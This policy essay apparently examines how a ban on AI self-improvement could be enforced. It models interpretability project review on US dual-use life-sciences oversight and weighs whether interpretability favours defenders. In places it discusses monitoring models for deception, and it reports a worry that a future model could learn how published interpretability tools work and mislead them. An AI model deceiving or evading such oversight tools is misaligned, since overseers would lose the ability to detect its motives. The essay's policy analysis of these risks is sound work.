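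The 26% covers all research and development. If safety made up a fifth of the work, and Claude led 90% of the safety work and 10% of the capability work, its overall share would be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The share would be the same if Claude led 26% of each. In the first case, the company might be using AI mostly for exempt work, while in the second it would be using AI mostly to build better models.

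OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These categories describe the activity, not its purpose. An agent monitoring a training run might be watching for deception, for a hardware fault that wastes computing time, or for both.

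The Straits Times reports METR's estimate that AI's help has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. This estimate is closer to what a ban is meant to prevent, because it concerns the effect on progress. But most of the speed-up came from help with coding, and interpretability researchers and capability engineers both write a lot of code. A regulator could use the estimate to detect that self-improvement was accelerating, but not to identify which projects were responsible.

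These assessments can also go out of date quickly. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic still judged the risk from automated AI research to be low, and METR's tests supported that. By November, as Constantin notes, the company had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

To enforce the 14-day rule, an evaluator would need records of each project that show what the team asked the new model to do and why, which models the team changed, and who received the results. Companies may already have much of this information, since agents leave logs of their work. But OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and an evaluator could not read nearly that much output. Another AI would probably have to sort the logs into safety and capability work, and it would face the same borderline cases as the filter on Fable.

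## Dual-use review in the life sciences as a model

Biologists have long had to separate useful research from dangerous research before anyone knows the results. A study of how bird flu spreads can help doctors prepare for a pandemic, but it could also help someone start one. US policy calls such work dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could readily use to cause serious harm. Federal agencies have reviewed it since 2012. Their rules offer a model for reviewing interpretability projects one at a time instead of exempting all of them.

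### From listed agents to listed outcomes

Under the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), agencies looked for projects that used any of 15 agents, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and botulinum toxin. They then checked whether the project was likely to do one of seven things:

- make the agent more harmful
- weaken immunity or a vaccine, without a clinical or agricultural reason
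- help the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- make it more stable or easier to spread
- change which hosts or tissues it infects
- make a host population more susceptible
- re-create an extinct agent on the list

Finally, they judged whether someone could directly misapply the results to threaten health, farming, the environment or national security. The policy combined a test of the research activity with a test of its possible effects. It presumed that researchers had good intentions, and apart from the exception for vaccines, their motives made no difference to whether a project needed review.

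The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) widened the rules and divided them into two categories. Category 1 kept the earlier structure, with a much longer list of agents and nine effects. Category 2 covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic and required a stricter review of work intended to make one more contagious, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the policy "vastly expands" what institutions must review.

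The policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement took more than 14 months. The order also called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful in ways that could have serious consequences for society.

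The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) uses almost the same seven effects but covers research on any biological agent, not just those on a list. Federal agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these effects and could seriously harm society. If a project only has the potential for such an effect, an agency may fund it after an independent review.

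| | 2012 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 15 | A much longer list, plus any potential pandemic pathogen | Any biological agent |
| Effects covered | 7 | 9 in Category 1, 4 in Category 2 | 7 |
| Strictest outcome | Refuse or end funding | Refuse or end funding | Automatic ban on funding |

The new policy defines "potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial, but it doesn't define "substantial risk". That phrase can determine whether an experiment needs a review or is forbidden. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

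### How a review proceeds

Before applying for a federal grant, the lead researcher must decide whether the project falls under the 2026 policy and confirm the answer in writing. An official at the university or company certifies the application. If the project might be covered, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the researcher write a first analysis of the project's risks and benefits.

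The funding agency checks the researcher's answer. If it wants to fund a project with dangerous potential, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, including changes that keep the experiment from becoming a forbidden one. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the agency decides. In a public health emergency, or for work critical to national security, the body can finish in 30 days.

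If an approved experiment unexpectedly turns into the forbidden kind, the researcher must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The national body can also audit up to a quarter of each year's declarations that a project is harmless.

The 2012 policy set out the widest range of conditions. An agency could ask for a different experiment, tighter security, or limits on when and how the researchers communicated their results. If those measures were not enough, the agency could ask the researchers to remove details from a paper, or it could classify the research or end its funding. For Category 2 research, the 2024 policy also required that there be no equally effective but less risky way to answer the same question.

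### The record of these reviews

The first major test came from two experiments that altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. In December 2011 a federal advisory board, the NSABB, recommended that journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. After the researchers revised their papers, the board supported publication. The US health secretary agreed on 20 April 2012, according to a statement listed in NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

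*Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012) presented the government's new policy to university administrators three weeks after it was issued, using H5N1 as the case study. The altered viruses already existed by the time the board saw the papers, so the board could influence who read the method, but it was too late to ask for a safer experiment.

In 2014 the government made institutions responsible for spotting such projects early. HHS, the federal health department, said this was because institutions know their own research best. That autumn the government also paused funding for some work on flu and coronaviruses. In 2017 HHS began a special review of proposals likely to create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens.

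The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found serious gaps in that review. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) criticised the department for not explaining "reasonably anticipated", the standard funding agencies had to use to decide which proposals to refer. GAO looked at two reviewed awards that involved making such pathogens more transmissible. The number could be small because the work is rare or because agencies failed to refer some of it, and the department had no way to be sure which. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported that outsiders also knew little about who sat on the review group.

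Lists of agents also caused problems. Officials told GAO that adding the COVID-19 virus to a separate list of regulated pathogens would have burdened testing and treatment centres with inspections and paperwork during the pandemic. A list of AI models could similarly burden many users, since a widely used model may also be one of the most capable.

Some things have improved. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" as something experts would expect with more than a trivial likelihood. *High Risk Research* (GAO, 2026) reports that federal departments had adopted 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made on pathogen research in the past decade. But by December 2025 the health department had not carried out the 2023 recommendations on consistent terms and openness. GAO also found no broad agreement on how far the riskiest research had directly led to vaccines or treatments. If reviewers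 still disagree about the benefits years later, they will struggle to weigh them in advance.

The frequent policy changes also delay research. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff judged the 2024 policy, note that the government quickly rescinded it. After the 2026 policy came out, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept suspect projects on hold until agencies had written guidance and set up the national review body, tasks due in October and November 2026. A researcher whose project stopped in mid-2025 had therefore waited more than a year without a reviewer in place.

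None of this shows how many dangerous experiments the rules prevented. Researchers may have dropped or changed risky plans without telling anyone, and the department shares little about the reviews it completes.

### An equivalent for interpretability

A similar system for AI would need a list of models, which could include each developer's most capable models, any unreleased model, and any model that does AI research. The list would apply to both the subject model and the explainer, because Ban RSI's proposal restricts the AI doing the work, whichever model it studies.

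The list of activities could come from research that people have already done:

- finding parts of a model that it can do without
- tracing poor performance to a model's training data or design
- bringing out an ability that a model does not normally show
- using internal features as rewards or penalties in training
- writing training data to fill gaps found in a model's features
- designing a new architecture from an explanation of an old one

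A project that used a listed model but was unlikely to involve any of these activities would need only a written declaration. If one of these activities was a likely by-product, a committee at the company would review the project. If one was the aim, or if the company planned to keep a changed model, the project would go to a national body. That body would need experts in interpretability, training large models and security, none of whom could work for the companies under review.

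Reviewers could attach conditions in increasing order of severity:

1. The company keeps complete logs of the AI's work.
2. Safety staff and outside evaluators get the findings, and engineers working on new models have to wait.
3. The researchers publish their conclusions without the details needed to apply them.
4. The company uses a changed model only for tests and then deletes it, along with any steering directions or training data taken from it.
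5. The project does not go ahead.

The second condition has no close counterpart in biology, where reviewers seldom need to keep a result from the researcher's own colleagues.

### A labelling project and a feature-reward project

Suppose a developer wants its newest model to label all of its own neurons so that the safety team can search the labels for signs of deception. The model is on the list, so the lead researcher has to make a declaration. Although the project does not aim to make the model more capable, a complete catalogue of labels could easily help engineers find neurons to remove or trace the cause of wrong answers. The project therefore goes to the company's committee.

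The committee would first look for a less risky way to answer the question. The AI could label only the neurons most active when the model deceives someone in a test. This might produce a few thousand labels instead of millions, with far fewer useful for other purposes. But it might also miss a neuron that matters in a kind of deception nobody has tested, so the safety team could reasonably ask for the full catalogue.

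If the committee agreed, it could let the team publish what it learned about deception but keep the catalogue away from engineers designing the next model. The company would log every search. If a researcher noticed that a large group of neurons did nothing useful, the team would have to stop and report it, as biologists must when an experiment becomes dangerous. This would be sensible, but it depends on the researcher reporting a discovery that the employer would value.

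Suppose the same developer wants to train its newest model against hallucination with Goodfire's method, in which probes on internal features supply the rewards. Using features as rewards is the project's aim, so the case goes straight to the national body. The reviewers would again ask about alternatives. The body could approve the probes but refuse the training, since probes alone achieved just over half of the reduction in false claims in Goodfire's experiment. The developer would answer that refusing the training gives up the rest of that reduction.

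The body might instead allow the training on a test copy. It could require the developer to reserve a second set of probes for auditors and keep it out of training. It could also require tests of the model's AI research ability before and after training. The developer could not use the trained model in its own research until evaluators had seen the results. Restricting publication would achieve little, because Goodfire has already published the method.

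If a regulator copied the 2026 policy instead of the earlier ones, how lawmakers define "capability gain" could matter more than anything the reviewers decide. If the term includes making fewer factual errors, the project has a forbidden aim, and reviewers would have no reason to discuss conditions because no safeguard could make it permissible. They can review the project normally if the term excludes reliability.

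### Where the comparison fails

The biological rules on dual-use research mainly address misuse by outsiders, such as a terrorist or a hostile state using a method that a scientist published. A ban on AI improving AI is meant to slow progress that could come from the researchers' own company, and leaving a method out of a paper would not keep it from the company's engineers. The rules on enhanced pathogens are a better match because they also cover accidents, such as a virus escaping from the researchers' own laboratory.

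Listing models is also less useful than listing biological agents. Research on a harmless bacterium is usually safe, but a finding about a tiny model can apply to a large one. The team that designed H3 used two-layer models that no list would include. Dropping the list and covering any model, as the 2026 policy does with biological agents, would solve this but would also cover almost every student project in the field.

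Even good reviewers might approve the findings that matter most. The 2024 policy excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. Few experts in March 2022 would have expected the study of induction heads to lead to something like H3, so a committee that approved the study would have followed the rules.

The biological rules depend on federal money. Institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the 2026 policy, which acknowledges that stopping all dangerous research would take a new law. The 2025 executive order had set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps. In March 2025 members of Congress introduced a bill to create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, but according to GAO the board's job would be to review and approve federal funding. Leading AI companies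 pay for their research with private investment and sales, so losing eligibility for grants would hardly affect them. An AI version would need a licence that companies must hold before training or using a model, or a law that applies to them directly.

The work would also outpace review. If each project took 60 hours, as Sonnet's repair of Opus did, one agent could finish 36 projects during a 90-day review, and a company can run thousands of agents. Reviewers would therefore have to approve whole research programmes and rely on the agents or their supervisors to report surprising findings.

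Random audits would help more than one might expect. Suppose a company declares 1,000 projects harmless and 10 of the declarations are wrong. If auditors check a quarter of them and always recognise a mistake, the chance that they miss all ten is about

0.75^10 ≈ 6%

The auditors would probably learn that the company's declarations were unreliable. But on average they would catch only two or three of the ten projects, and engineers could already be using the results of the rest.

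The 2026 policy's treatment of computational biology fits AI surprisingly well. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even designing a new virus, unless it involves countries, institutions or people that the government considers a security concern. The rules apply once someone plans to make the virus. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose to have officials monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. The equivalent for interpretability would not restrict the findings but would review the training run that uses them. Inspectors in biology can look for the laboratory, materials and skilled people needed to turn a design into a virus, but an AI company can turn a finding into a new model with the same computers, and often the same agents, that produced the finding.

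### Whether interpretability favours defenders

How strict reviewers should be depends partly on whether the research helps attackers or defenders more. Hobbhahn borrows this question from biosecurity in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*. Creating a deadly virus in order to develop a vaccine favours attackers, because the virus will certainly exist afterwards but the vaccine may not work. Even if it does, an attacker may be able to change the virus to get around it. Vaccines against whole families of viruses, better masks and better ventilation favour defenders, because nobody has to create a new threat to develop them.

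Hobbhahn puts most interpretability research in the second group, partly because a safety team can act on a warning immediately, for example by switching off a dangerous model, while an engineer still has to turn the same information into an improvement. Interpretability tools also work on existing models, so nobody has to build a more capable one to study. Researchers can use them during training, before release, and methods developed for one kind of network often work on another. Fast, automated tools might even catch dangerous circuits as they form, though Hobbhahn is unsure this will be realistic soon.

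The most important reason is that forbidding interpretability would hurt safety research more than capability research. An engineer can test whether a change raises a model's score without learning why it works. But a safety researcher who fears that a model is hiding its motives can't rely on its scores, and has to look inside the model at some point.

Hobbhahn allows for exceptions, since detailed study of one phenomenon may give defenders almost no advantage. Hobbhahn's example was Nanda's research on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Explaining grokking might help engineers make models learn faster. Nanda replied that this work was among the least worrying because it concerned toy models far from the state of the art, though that reason is less reassuring after H3.

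Potts points out other counterexamples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method to find the best image classifier of its time, and the discovery of register tokens improved image models built on transformers. The advantage in speed may also shrink, because AI agents can increasingly do the extra work that Hobbhahn assumes is needed to turn a finding into a better model.

Even if Hobbhahn is right, it follows only that interpretability helps safety more than it helps capabilities. A committee that weighs benefits against risks should approve a project that brings ten units of safety and one unit of capability. Ban RSI's wording allows safety work only if it "clearly" does not make AI more powerful, so the one unit could be enough to forbid the project. The argument is a good reason to prefer a review that weighs both effects over an exemption that requires no effect on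 capabilities.

Some people in AI safety doubt that defenders have the advantage, and a thought experiment shows why. In it, a sealed laboratory does only interpretability research. Its researchers can read everything others publish but can release nothing themselves. If the laboratory can train large models, it will probably learn how to build better ones. Even if it can only study existing models, it will collect knowledge that would speed up development if it got out.

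Unsealing the laboratory does not solve the problem. If it shares its findings with a few leading companies, they may use them to get better performance from their models. If it publishes them, anyone can do the same. If it keeps them secret for good, they do no harm but don't improve safety either. On this view, understanding a model's thinking better is dangerous without a reliable way to change that thinking. An activity test that exempts reading a model and restricts steering it would then be the wrong way round.

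The thought experiment overstates the risks of sharing. It assumes that any use by a leading company advances capabilities, yet Anthropic has used interpretability to investigate whether its models were deceiving people. It also omits the option of the laboratory giving a regulator only its verdict on a model, much like an audit whose findings the developer never sees.

In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, Park proposed a less strict option, an encrypted or offline library that safety researchers would share. Park worried mainly that a future model, probably trained on most of the internet, could learn how any published tool works and how to mislead it. This secrecy protects a tool from both the model and rival engineers, much as classification protects a biological method.

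Secrecy also keeps out critics. OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for neurons, so outside researchers could show that many of them were wrong. A secret library would need enough independent members to catch such mistakes, but each new member would make it harder to keep the findings from people building more capable models.
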